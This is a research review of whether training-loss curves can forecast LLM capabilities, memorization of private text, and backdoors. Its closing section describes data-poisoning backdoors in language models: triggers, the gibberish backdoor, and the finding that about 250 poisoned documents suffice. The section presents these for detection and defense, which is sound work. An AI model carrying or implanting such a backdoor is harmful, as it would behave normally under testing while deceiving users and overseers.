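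The gain was largest on two programming tests. There, the small models' accuracy was almost no help in predicting which collection would produce the better large model, while their likelihoods predicted this correctly about 80 percent of the time. On two mathematics tests, neither measure did much better than chance. The likelihoods were useful there only when Magnusson and colleagues also judged the large models by the likelihood they assigned to the right answers, rather than by accuracy.

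On half of the ten multiple-choice tests, the best measures for small models were the probability of the right answer and the total probability of all the options, right and wrong. Measures that penalized probability on wrong options did no better than accuracy until the experiments used nearly as much compute as the full-size run. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total may reflect how much a model has read about the subject. A developer who sees the likelihood of right answers in virology rise should check whether the likelihood of plausible wrong answers is rising just as fast.

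Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the likelihood and predict accuracy directly from training compute C:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

They fit A and α separately for each benchmark, after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that random guessing scores zero. If α were 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would halve the left-hand side, so accuracy would rise from 10 percent to 32 percent and then to 56 percent. Krajewski and colleagues don't explain why the formula works. One possible reason is that, for the ten-token answer, minus the logarithm of the score is ten times the loss per token, so the formula holds if that loss follows a power law.

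The Apple team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to the runs that used less compute and predicted the accuracy of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on science questions to 5.6 on mathematical word problems. In another comparison, the direct forecast had an average error of 1.5 points. Two versions of the usual method, which first predicts the likelihood of the right answer and then converts it to an accuracy, had errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points. The team attributes the difference to errors in the first stage that grow in the second.

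So once a score has begun to rise, it may predict later scores better than the likelihood does, but this is little help with a skill the model doesn't yet have. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. They found that forecasts became reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which differed between benchmarks. Each of their data points also comes from a finished model, as does each one in Zhang, Jin and colleagues' *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), which estimates the best scores that fine-tuned models reach for a given amount of pretraining. For difficult mathematics, that limit kept rising as newer models appeared.

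### A forecast within one run

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, come closest to the forecast a developer would want. They run the model under test on a solution worked out by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and record its predictions at each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the expert's next step when given the earlier ones. This method gives hundreds of measurements per problem, compared with one from the test score.

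Each of the 80 "proxy metrics" combines one of ten measures with one of eight ways of weighting the tokens. One measure is how often the expert's token is among the model's five most probable, and one weighting emphasizes rare tokens. On reasoning tests that were not used to build the ranking method, its ranking of 18 models had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true scores, compared with 0.36 for the loss on general web text.

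The forecast used the public checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Curves fitted to the first 80,000 steps predicted its accuracy at step 1.4 million on ten multiple-choice tests. The average error was 2.4 percentage points for the proxy metrics, 5.9 for the general loss and 5.5 for a curve fitted to training steps alone. The proxies were the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, and much of their average advantage comes from avoiding large errors, such as those of around ten points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

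This is a real forecast from the first 6 percent of a run, which few methods in the literature provide. It is less clear whether it would give early warning of a new skill. On HellaSwag, all three methods already fitted the accuracy well during those first 80,000 steps, so the score was already moving and the forecast predicted how far it would go. On harder reasoning tests, where early scores are often indistinguishable from guessing, Patel and colleagues showed that the proxies follow smooth curves during pretraining. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the early proxies can predict accuracy on those tests. The evidence also comes from a single run of a single model.

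### A jump in the likelihood itself

These forecasts all assume that something improves smoothly before the score does. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found several skills for which the likelihood apparently did not improve smoothly before the score did. They studied Pythia models in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs from different random seeds at each size.

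The researchers used four simple tasks and examined prompts one at a time. In one task, the model reads a string, then reads it again without its last token, and has to supply that token. In the others, it has to complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two named people receives something. The researchers counted a skill as present when the model gave the right token the highest probability, and they searched each run for the first checkpoint where this happened.

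The probability of the right token stayed very small until that point, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump, because probability is continuous and each answer is a single token. Timing varied widely between runs that differed only in seed. On the string-copying task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned earlier on average.

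Baherwani and colleagues then looked for the cause by transplanting attention patterns. An attention pattern specifies how much each position in the text draws on every earlier position. They ran the prompt through the checkpoint just after the jump and recorded each attention head's pattern. Then they ran it through the checkpoint just before the jump, forcing one head at a time to use its later pattern, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. When they transplanted the 16 patterns with the largest effects all at once, the earlier model reached most of the later model's performance. In the copying task, two of these heads had changed from nearly uniform attention, one to a previous-token pattern and the other to a copying pattern, which are the two halves of an induction circuit.

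This is causal evidence that the earlier model lacked the attention patterns but already had most of the other things it needed. The result calls for some caution because the researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they used to show the recovery. But some important heads were shared across prompts. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of important heads for different copying prompts overlapped by 23 percent on average, compared with about 5 percent for heads chosen at random.

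The transplant can't give early warning because it requires the later checkpoint. A developer might instead take attention patterns from an earlier, finished run, but Baherwani and colleagues did not try this, and attention heads in two runs with different seeds don't correspond one to one.

Within a run, the likelihood also jumped at different times for different prompts on the same task, so a smooth average likelihood on a benchmark may hide many sudden changes. Similarly, the overall training loss may be a sum of separate steps in the loss on single tokens. If a test contains 1,000 prompts whose jumps are spread over 20,000 steps, the first 50 jumps will provide early warning of the other 950. However, an ordinary test score would provide this warning too, because the model begins to answer each prompt correctly at the checkpoint where the likelihood jumps.

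### Would closer measurement find an earlier movement?

Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the run, so a rise that takes several hundred steps looks like a jump. Imagine a probability that grows tenfold every 250 steps:

| Step after the first checkpoint | Probability of the right token | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | 9.9 |
| 250 | 0.0005 | 7.6 |
| 500 | 0.005 | 5.3 |
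| 750 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Someone who saw only the first and last rows would think the model had learned the answer suddenly. Checkpoints every 50 steps would clearly show the loss falling steadily long before the model got the answer right.

Baherwani and colleagues report the probability of the right token rather than its logarithm, which might also hide movement in the existing checkpoints. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 leaves the probability "very small", but it lowers the loss by 4.6 nats. Recomputing the curves as losses would take little compute, since the checkpoints are public and each measurement takes one pass over a short prompt. Their result shows that the probability gave no useful warning at Pythia's checkpoint spacing, but not whether the loss did. In a side experiment, they trained new 160-million-parameter models for 5,000 steps and tested them every ten steps,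 but they did this to compare ways of preparing a model for training, not to look for early movement.

Some skills probably show no earlier movement, however closely anyone looks, because learning part of the solution doesn't improve the model's predictions. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on strings of random bits in which each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. The output was 1 if an odd number of the three were 1, and otherwise 0. A model that has found only two of the three bits still can't do better than chance, because the third decides the answer. The loss on each output bit stayed flat and then dropped abruptly. When the researchers biased the attention towards the right input bits, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

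Internal measurements gave no obvious early warning here either. In the drop that Baherwani and colleagues examined closely, the attention of two heads went from nearly uniform to concentrated on the relevant bits in the same window in which the loss fell. The induction circuit is more encouraging, since in Howe's small models the previous-token head formed well before copying appeared. This may be because the head is useful for other predictions, so training can build it before the rest of the circuit exists. If every part of a mechanism is useless without the others, there may be no sign of it in either the likelihood or the parts until they all come together.

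The length of the text also matters. In another artificial task, where the model had to apply a simple local rule to a row of cells, the wait before any progress grew with the number of cells. With 512 cells, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. Biasing the attention towards the right cells cut the wait to about 100 steps at every length. On this evidence, skills that require finding a few relevant items in a long text would be the hardest to foresee from the likelihood. Baherwani and colleagues note that their artificial tasks use fixed positions, and that patterns which depend on content, such as induction, may behave differently. Their language experiments cover only elementary skills in models below a billion parameters.

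### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Variation between seeds limits any forecast based on earlier runs. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters: models that had learned a general method and models that had not. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

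Both sides of the emergence dispute could be right, because individual models can differ sharply in ability while the chance that a model succeeds rises smoothly with size. Suppose that chance is 20 percent at one size, 45 percent at the next and 70 percent at the one after. If a researcher trains only one model of each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by a success, and the researcher may conclude that the largest size was necessary.

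The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with the loss on the hardest token in each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. They also found two clusters with a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values in 80 different ways, then trained each version further on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. With 10 percent exam questions in the mixture, some versions scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, and the others scored at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The loss on the answers also split into two clusters, but the distribution of the general training loss had a single smooth peak, so a developer could not have identified the failed versions from the general loss.

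One result favours likelihoods. With only 5 percent exam questions, most versions had an accuracy near zero, yet their losses on the answers still formed clusters that were not visible in the accuracy. It would be worth testing whether the loss also separates future successes from failures early in a run, since Zhao and colleagues compared models at the end of training. The setup is also artificial, because the model could already answer such questions before the researchers damaged it.

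In a third experiment, 80 small models learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Most six-layer models learned the correct rule and scored 100 percent on new sentences that distinguished the two rules, but some scored zero. A forecast based on an earlier run of the same size could therefore have been completely wrong. Forecasts for such a skill should be probabilities, but estimating them takes many runs, which is too expensive for the largest models. Patel and colleagues' forecast for OLMo-3-7B has the same limitation, because one run cannot show how much the result depends on the seed.

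### Skills without a test

Each of these likelihoods requires a known right answer. Magnusson and colleagues needed the answers to their benchmark questions, Patel and colleagues needed expert solutions, and Baherwani and colleagues needed the correct next token for each prompt. Likelihoods still let a developer start earlier than test scores would, because an expert can write a solution to a problem that the model cannot solve, and the developer can track that solution's likelihood from the first checkpoint. Patel and colleagues propose this for fields such as drug discovery and protein design, where current models are not yet competent, and a developer could do the same for dangerous tasks.

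Even for a known task, a model that finds a different method might assign a low probability to the expert's steps and still reach the right result. Patel and colleagues have not tested their metrics on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions with tools and can usually reach the goal in many ways. For a task that nobody has thought of, there is no solution to measure, so tracking the likelihood of right answers can give early warning only of capabilities that someone already had in mind.

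## Memorized text: can the loss curve show it before training ends?

Developers who worry that a model will reproduce a customer's address or a chapter of a novel have the text from the start, so they can measure the model's loss on it at every checkpoint. However, it is hard to tell whether a low loss means that the model has memorized the passage or just that the passage is easy to predict.

### The extraction test

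Researchers usually define verbatim memorization by an extraction test. They give the model the first k tokens of a training text and let it continue by always choosing the most probable next token. If the continuation matches the original exactly, the text is "k-extractable". Studies of the Pythia models often use a 32-token prefix and a 32-token continuation.

A text's average loss does not determine whether it passes the extraction test. Suppose a model gives 31 of the 32 correct tokens a probability of 0.99, but gives the remaining one 0.3 and ranks a wrong token higher. The average loss is only 0.05 nats, yet the text fails. If the model instead gives every correct token a probability of 0.4 and ranks no other token higher, the average loss is 0.92 nats and the text passes.

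The test can also give different results on different machines. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that 10 to 20 percent of the sequences an earlier study had listed as memorized could not be extracted again. They suspect that small numerical differences in hardware and software are the cause.

A bigger problem is that a model can complete a text it never memorized. Licence notices, form letters and numbered lists are often predictable enough for a good model to continue correctly, which also makes their loss low. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) read through the sequences that Pythia-6.9B reproduced though they seemed rare in its training data. Of these, 54 percent followed a template, 21 percent were variants of other texts, 17 percent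 continued a pattern such as a number sequence, and 8 percent combined common phrases. The model could complete some of these sequences at a checkpoint saved before it had trained on them.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) report a more extreme case in *Train Once, Answer All*, where they retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with ten experiments built into its data. In one experiment, the model completed 74.4 percent of the test sequences word for word, although none had appeared verbatim in training. A model may therefore still produce a text after a developer deletes every exact copy from its training data.

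### What to compare the loss with

The most direct remedy is to compare the model with a reference model that was not trained on the text. A licence notice might have a loss of 0.2 nats in both models. A private email might have a loss of 0.9 nats in the model and 3.4 in the reference model. Of the two, only the email has been learned from the model's training data, even though its loss is higher.

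The comparison is only fair if the reference model is otherwise just as good. Huang and colleagues achieved this by continuing training twice from the same Pythia checkpoint on the same data, but inserting some new texts in only one of the two runs. These texts came from web pages published after the original training data was collected. Doing the same for a whole pretraining run would double the compute needed. A smaller reference model takes less compute to train, but it has a higher loss on most texts, so a gap in loss could just reflect the difference in quality.

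A developer can also compare a model with its own earlier checkpoint. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a text's memorization as the average loss on validation texts minus the loss on the text itself. They then measure how much this changes between the checkpoints just before and just after the model trains on the text:

memorization delta = (validation loss − text loss) after − (validation loss − text loss) before

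If the validation loss falls from 3.00 to 2.98 and the text's loss falls from 3.10 to 2.80, the delta is 0.28 nats, the difference between the two drops. Boilerplate distorts this measure less because its loss was already low. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, memorization of a stretch of training data was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, and the effect was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million. But Choi and colleagues wanted to check whether a developer had trained on the data it claimed to have used, so they could average over many texts. For a single text, the delta overlaps with the ordinary variation among texts the model never saw. It also shows only that the text had an effect, which may fade.

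Planted strings, or "canaries", avoid the problem of predictable text altogether. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues inserted random strings into training data and ranked each one by its likelihood among all the strings that could have been inserted instead. Their measure is called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

A random six-digit number has a million possible values. If the model has learned nothing about the planted number, that number will typically rank around 500,000th by likelihood, and its exposure will be about 1 bit. If the model assigns it a higher probability than all the others, its exposure is 19.9 bits. Because the number is random, the model can't have inferred it from general knowledge.

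Canaries show how readily a run memorizes strings of a certain kind, but they don't identify the real texts at risk. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that canaries made of rare tokens were the easiest to memorize and those made of random tokens the hardest. Standard loss-based tests gave no signal for ordinary texts that appeared only once, so a canary of rare tokens may make a run look riskier than it is for ordinary prose.

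Another comparison uses texts with the same content in different words. For *FictionalQA* (2025), Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues generated news articles, blog posts and other documents about invented events, and fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5 percent these documents and 95 percent ordinary web text. They held back some documents about the same events. At first the loss fell on both sets of documents. As the training documents were repeated, their loss kept falling, but the loss on the held-back documents began to rise. The models' ability to reproduce the last 50 tokens of a document word for word was close to zero before training, and stayed there for the held-back documents.

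A developer could copy this design by writing a paraphrase of each sensitive text, keeping the paraphrase out of training, and tracking the model's loss on both versions. If both losses fall together, the model is probably learning the content or the style. If only the loss on the original falls, it is probably learning the wording. Either kind of learning may matter for private text, since a model can reveal an address without quoting the letter it came from.

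### Forecasting what the finished model will reproduce

These comparisons show what a model has memorized so far. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) made the first large attempt to forecast what a model will have memorized by the end of training, in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*. They applied the extraction test to the start of each 2,048-token training sequence, and predicted that the finished 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would reproduce whatever a smaller or partly trained model could reproduce.

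Precision is the share of predicted sequences that the finished model reproduced. Recall is the share of reproduced sequences that the forecast had predicted. The table also gives the approximate compute for each forecast, assuming compute is proportional to model size times the number of training tokens.

| Model used for the forecast | Share of the full run's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
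| 70M, fully trained | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 1B, fully trained | 8% | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| 6.9B, fully trained | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B, early checkpoint | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12B, middle checkpoint | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B, late checkpoint | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

High precision is of limited use to a developer who wants to be sure that a sensitive text is safe. If the finished model will reproduce 1,000 private records and the early checkpoint reveals about 500, the developer has no reason to suspect the rest. Biderman and colleagues point out that a false alarm wastes a cheap test run, but a missed case can mean paying for the full training of a model that leaks private data. An earlier draft of their paper reported much higher recall because of a coding error, and they revised their conclusions after correcting it.

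Recall is low partly because a small model can memorize little. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of sequences the forecasting model reproduced, relative to the finished one. For the 70-million-parameter model this ratio is 0.21, so its recall could not have exceeded 0.21 even if every prediction had been right. (The 12-billion-parameter model has about 170 times as many parameters but memorized only about five times as many sequences, so memorization grows much more slowly than size.) A forecast with higher recall therefore needs a looser criterion than full extraction, such as a low loss or a partial match.

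The early checkpoint also misses many texts that the model memorizes later. Biderman and colleagues tested the checkpoints only on the first 23 million sequences, which the model had already processed by the early checkpoint. That checkpoint could reproduce only about 54 percent as many of them as the final one could, so many became extractable long after the model first trained on them. This may be because more copies appeared later, or because the model became better at predicting text in general.

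The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2023 study as showing that intermediate checkpoints predict memorization better than smaller finished models. The corrected figures don't support this at equal compute. With 58 percent of the compute needed to train the 12-billion-parameter model fully, the finished 6.9-billion-parameter model had a recall of 0.795 and the 12-billion-parameter checkpoint had 0.711. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of sequences, but the 2023 paper also concludes that checkpoints are similarly ineffective after accounting for compute.

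### Does the loss separate earlier than the test?

Eichin and colleagues tried the looser criterion. For each of several Pythia models, they took 128 sequences, half of which the finished model could reproduce. Within each half, 32 sequences appeared more than five times in the training data and 32 appeared up to five times. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average loss on the frequent memorized sequences had separated from that of the others by step 256, and the average loss on the rare memorized sequences had done so by step 1,000. Both steps are within the first 1 percent of the run.

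Memorization can hardly explain this separation for the rare sequences. Step 1,000 is 0.7 percent of the way through training, so if a text has five copies at random positions in the data, there is only about a 3 percent chance that the model has processed any of them by then. The memorized sequences were probably easier to predict from the start, or had near-copies that the count missed. The low loss may still be useful for forecasting, since it seems to identify texts that are easy to memorize, but it isn't evidence that the model has memorized them yet.

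Eichin and colleagues then trained a simple linear classifier to tell the two halves apart using measurements from one checkpoint at a time. At step 10,000, it classified 84.4 percent of the sequences correctly using only the loss. Adding measurements of the gradient raised its accuracy to 90.6 percent at that step, and to a peak of 96.1 percent by step 40,000. The loss was less informative in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where accuracy at step 10,000 was 77.3 percent with the loss alone and 88.3 percent with the gradient measurements added. This is probably because larger models predict ordinary text better, so its loss is closer to that of memorized text.

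The additional measurements describe how training on other data affects a text. One of them, "self alignment", is high if an update on the text moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the text's loss. Another measures whether updates on other texts raise or lower the text's loss. The researchers calculated these values by simulating an update at each saved checkpoint. They had to leave out the optimizer's momentum because Pythia's developers did not publish it.

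These results are much better than those from 2023, but on an easier problem. Half of the sample was memorized, and the share in a real corpus is far smaller. If the model were going to memorize 1 percent of a million sequences, and the classifier were right 90.6 percent of the time on both kinds, it would correctly flag about 9,100 sequences and wrongly flag about 93,000. The gain from the gradient measurements at step 10,000 was eight sequences out of 128. The classifier was also trained on labels from the finished model. During a live run, a developer would have to use a classifier trained on an earlier run, and Eichin and colleagues did not test whether that would work. They call the prediction a proof of concept and say that computing their measurements for a whole training set is infeasible. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* still lists predicting memorization as an open problem.

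### The loss on one text over time

When a model trains on a text, its loss on that text drops, then rises most of the way back as training continues on other data. For example, a loss of 3.0 nats might fall to 2.6 after the first copy and rise to 2.9, then fall to 2.4 after a second copy and rise to 2.7. If each new copy arrives before the model has forgotten the last one, the loss falls further with each copy until the model can reproduce the text.

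Huang and colleagues measured the first part of this curve by inserting a text once and testing the model every ten steps. The length of the longest passage it could reproduce peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, probably because the optimizer's momentum keeps pushing the weights in the same direction. When trained with batches of 128 sequences, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced only about 12 tokens at the peak. Larger batches gave shorter passages, and Pythia's pretraining batches had 1,024 sequences, so a model of this size or smaller is very unlikely to memorize an arbitrary text from one exposure. Bordt and Pawelczyk saw the same pattern for whole batches, whose likelihood jumped right after the model trained on them and later lost much of that gain.

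Repetition has to be fairly frequent to overcome this. Huang and colleagues' smallest model, with 160 million parameters, memorized only some texts when a copy appeared every 10,000 to 100,000 sequences, or roughly every 10 to 100 steps. Of the sequences memorized by a model with 6.9 billion parameters, 94 percent appeared at least once in every 5 million sequences, or about every 4,900 steps. This suggests that larger models retain more between copies.

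Eichin and colleagues suggest why some texts need so many copies. Updates on other data increasingly pushed the loss on frequent memorized sequences back up, mainly by changing the lowest layers, so the model had to relearn them repeatedly. Other data hardly affected the rare memorized sequences. This makes sense if the rare sequences are mostly templates and familiar patterns, as Huang and colleagues found, because training on other data would maintain the same patterns.

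Memorization depends on when a text appears in training as well as how often. When Huang and colleagues inserted the same texts at different checkpoints, later checkpoints memorized longer passages. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), the texts a model had trained on most recently left the strongest trace in its likelihoods. Texts near the end of the data are therefore at the highest risk of being memorized, and there is the least time to detect it before training ends.

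In 2023, Biderman and colleagues suggested moving sensitive texts to the beginning of training, so that an early checkpoint could show whether the model would memorize them. They relied on an earlier finding that a text's position in training makes no difference, which later work has overturned. Moving the texts earlier may still be a good idea, because the model then has longer to forget them, but an early checkpoint can't show whether the model would have memorized them if they had come late.

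### When a high loss is the warning

In fine-tuning, a high loss can instead be an early sign of memorization. Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions. They paused when the median training loss had fallen by 95 percent, 20 to 40 percent of the way through the single pass over the data, and predicted that the model would memorize the examples that were still hard for it. Once a model has learned the general pattern, it can fit an odd or mislabelled example only by memorizing it.

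They used a different definition of memorization because a one-token answer is too short for an extraction test. They trained another 100 models on different subsets of the data and used them to estimate how strongly the finished model's behaviour on an example indicated that the example had been in its training data. They counted an example as memorized if the evidence favoured its having been in the training data by a factor of at least 55. This definition excludes boilerplate that any model could predict, which the extraction test may count as memorized. A developer therefore has to decide which kind of memorization matters before deciding whether to treat a high or a low loss as a warning sign.

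In one combination of model and dataset, the loss at the pause separated memorized examples from others with an AUC of 77.2 percent. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen memorized example gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-memorized one, so guessing gives 50 percent.) A measure of how well the model's internal representation of a question fitted its answer did about as well, at 77.6 percent, and has a natural threshold of zero. With that threshold, it caught an average of 65.8 percent of memorized examples over five combinations and wrongly flagged 23.3 percent of the others.

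This is a forecast, because the examples were not yet memorized when training was paused. But it misses a third of the examples that are later memorized, and most of its alarms are false. In one combination, 2.8 percent of examples were memorized. At the method's average detection and false-alarm rates, a dataset of 10,000 examples with that share memorized would give about 184 correct alarms and 2,265 false ones. That may be acceptable if the developer can remove or anonymize a quarter of the data. The method takes about two thirds of the computation of one pass through the data, compared with 100 passes for the full measurement.

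Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) use partial copying as the warning for models that generate longer texts (*Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*). They prompt the model with the start of a training text and count how many runs of four, five and six tokens in its output also occur in the real continuation. An output that matches only the first 10 of 20 tokens fails the extraction test but scores about 37 percent. In models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters, the median score of texts one epoch (one pass through the fine-tuning data) before the model memorized them was generally higher than that of texts it never memorized. But medians don't show how many false alarms a score threshold for flagging individual texts would give.

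Slack and Al Moubayed used the score to decide when to stop training. Much of the memorization happened before the validation loss reached its best value, so stopping at that point, as is usual, was too late to prevent it. Stopping once the average score on the training set exceeded 20 percent reduced memorization with little loss in performance. They picked this threshold because it worked well in their experiments, and another dataset might need a different one.

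### Acting while the run continues

The simplest check during pretraining is to run the extraction test on a list of sensitive texts at every checkpoint. If the model already reproduces a text, the 2023 figures suggest about a 90% chance that the finished model will too. If it doesn't, that is poor evidence that the text is safe, so the developer should also compare the model's loss on the text with its loss on a paraphrase or with a reference model's loss on the same text.

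The best response to a warning is probably to remove the remaining copies from the upcoming data, because the model will then tend to forget the text. Bordt and Pawelczyk have shown that adjusting the data during training is practical, although they did it to make a model learn some invented facts. Every 1,000 steps, their program measured the facts' likelihood under the model and adjusted how often they appeared in the upcoming data. At the end, the likelihood was 0.05, against a target of 0.08. To limit memorization, a developer could set a low target instead, but would also have to find near-copies, which exact matching misses.

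If the warning comes too late for that, the developer might be able to repair the model. Eichin and colleagues used measurements from as early as step 2,000 to choose a tiny fraction of the finished model's parameters and set them to zero. This nearly eliminated verbatim copying of the memorized sequences they tested, while the loss on the control texts rose by less than 0.1. They say they don't know what else the change affects. Huang and colleagues, however, found that existing methods for removing memorized text often fail and damage the model, because reproducing a text draws on the model's general language ability.

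Planted strings can guide decisions about the run as a whole. If their exposure rises faster than in earlier runs, the developer could deduplicate the remaining data more strictly. Choi's before-and-after comparison is better suited to checking which data went into the model, for example whether a supposedly deleted file is still in the training set.

None of this helps with a sensitive text that nobody has put on the list. Applying the extraction test to the whole training set takes a lot of computation, since just running the model over that data takes about a third as much as training it. Checking the batch losses takes less, because the training software already computes them. If a document comes up a second time with a much lower loss than a reference model gives it, the model has probably retained something from the first copy. A developer could search for such cases throughout the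 run and check them with the extraction test. The search would still miss a text that appears only once, including one so near the end of the data that the model has no time to forget it.

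## Behaviours implanted through poisoned training data

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor. An attacker can implant one by poisoning the training data, usually by adding documents that link the trigger to the behaviour. Much pretraining data comes from the public web, where almost anyone can publish.

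A probe set can miss an implanted behaviour if none of its texts contains the trigger, because its losses may then look normal. A developer can't add the trigger without knowing what it is, and guessing doesn't help much. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a poisoned language model behaved like a clean one on ordinary prompts, random characters and random tokens.

However, the poisoned documents all pass through training, and they usually contain the trigger, although the secret prompt in the *Winter Soldier* attack never appears in the training data. A developer who stored the loss on every training token would have a record of the attack, but would still have to find a few documents among millions.

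### Images that a network learns too quickly

The idea of finding poisoned examples by their loss comes from research on image classifiers. Typically, the attacker adds a pattern to some training images and labels them all as the same class, so that the network learns to predict that class whenever the pattern is present. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested nine attacks, each time poisoning 10 percent of a standard set of 50,000 small photographs. In every case, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few epochs, and in six cases the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. The network learns the pattern quickly because it is a shortcut, whereas learning what a cat looks like takes many epochs.

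It might seem enough to remove the images with the lowest loss, but Li and colleagues found that this doesn't work. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 images. After about 20 epochs, many clean images have a low loss as well. The researchers therefore changed the first 20 of 100 epochs to keep the two groups apart. During this period, the software minimizes:

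sign(loss − 0.5) × loss

If an image has a loss of 0.8, training lowers it as usual. If the loss has fallen to 0.3, the sign is negative, so the next update raises the loss again. The loss on clean images settles around 0.5, while the loss on many poisoned images falls too fast for the updates to hold it there.

At epoch 20, the software sets aside the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss, then raises the loss on them for the rest of training. This breaks the link between pattern and class even though at least nine tenths of the poisoned images are still in the training set. Across ten attacks on this photograph dataset, the average success rate fell from 97.7 to 7.7 percent, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. The most resistant attack still succeeded 29.8 percent of the time.

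This method defends against poisoning but doesn't tell the developer whether an attack occurred, because the software sets aside 1 percent of the images either way. On clean data, this precaution reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. The method also works only once the network has begun to learn the backdoor, so it detects backdoors rather than predicting them.

A later method, in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), records each example's loss over many epochs and compares the curve with those of examples known to be clean. It discards the examples whose curves differ most, then retrains the model. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) found that how easily a model learns a backdoor depends on the share of poisoned samples, the size of the trigger and the complexity of the model.

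### From many epochs to a single pass

These methods need several loss values for the same example, but a language model usually processes each pretraining document only once. The training software computes the loss before it updates the parameters, so the only value it can log shows how well earlier training prepared the model for the document, not what the model learned from it.

Poisoned documents can partly make up for this because they all train the same behaviour. If the model has learned something from the first hundred, its loss on the text after the trigger should be lower in the next hundred, much as the loss on a repeated text falls with each copy. But the developer would have to recognize that these documents belong together, although they are scattered across the training run.

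A low loss is also weaker evidence of poisoning in text than in images, because ordinary boilerplate has a low loss too. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) tried this check on a poisoned code model with 350 million parameters. The poisoned samples tended to have a lower loss, but the check worked less well against one of the attacks.

Some poisoned documents keep a high loss even after the model learns the backdoor. In one backdoor common in research, the trigger makes the model produce gibberish, so the poisoned documents contain random tokens. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, no model can get its average loss on these tokens below ln 200,000, or about 12.2 nats. As a model learns the backdoor, its loss on the first random tokens after the trigger might fall from 16 nats to about 12, which is still too high for a filter for low losses to flag. A filter for high losses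 might flag these documents, but it would also flag corrupted files in the training data.

### How many documents it takes, and when the behaviour appears

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used this gibberish backdoor to find out how much poisoned data an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received either half or twice that amount.

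The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016 percent. A 5-nat drop in the loss on every one of those tokens would have changed the average over the whole run by only 0.000008 nats. In its summary, Anthropic limits the result to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours.

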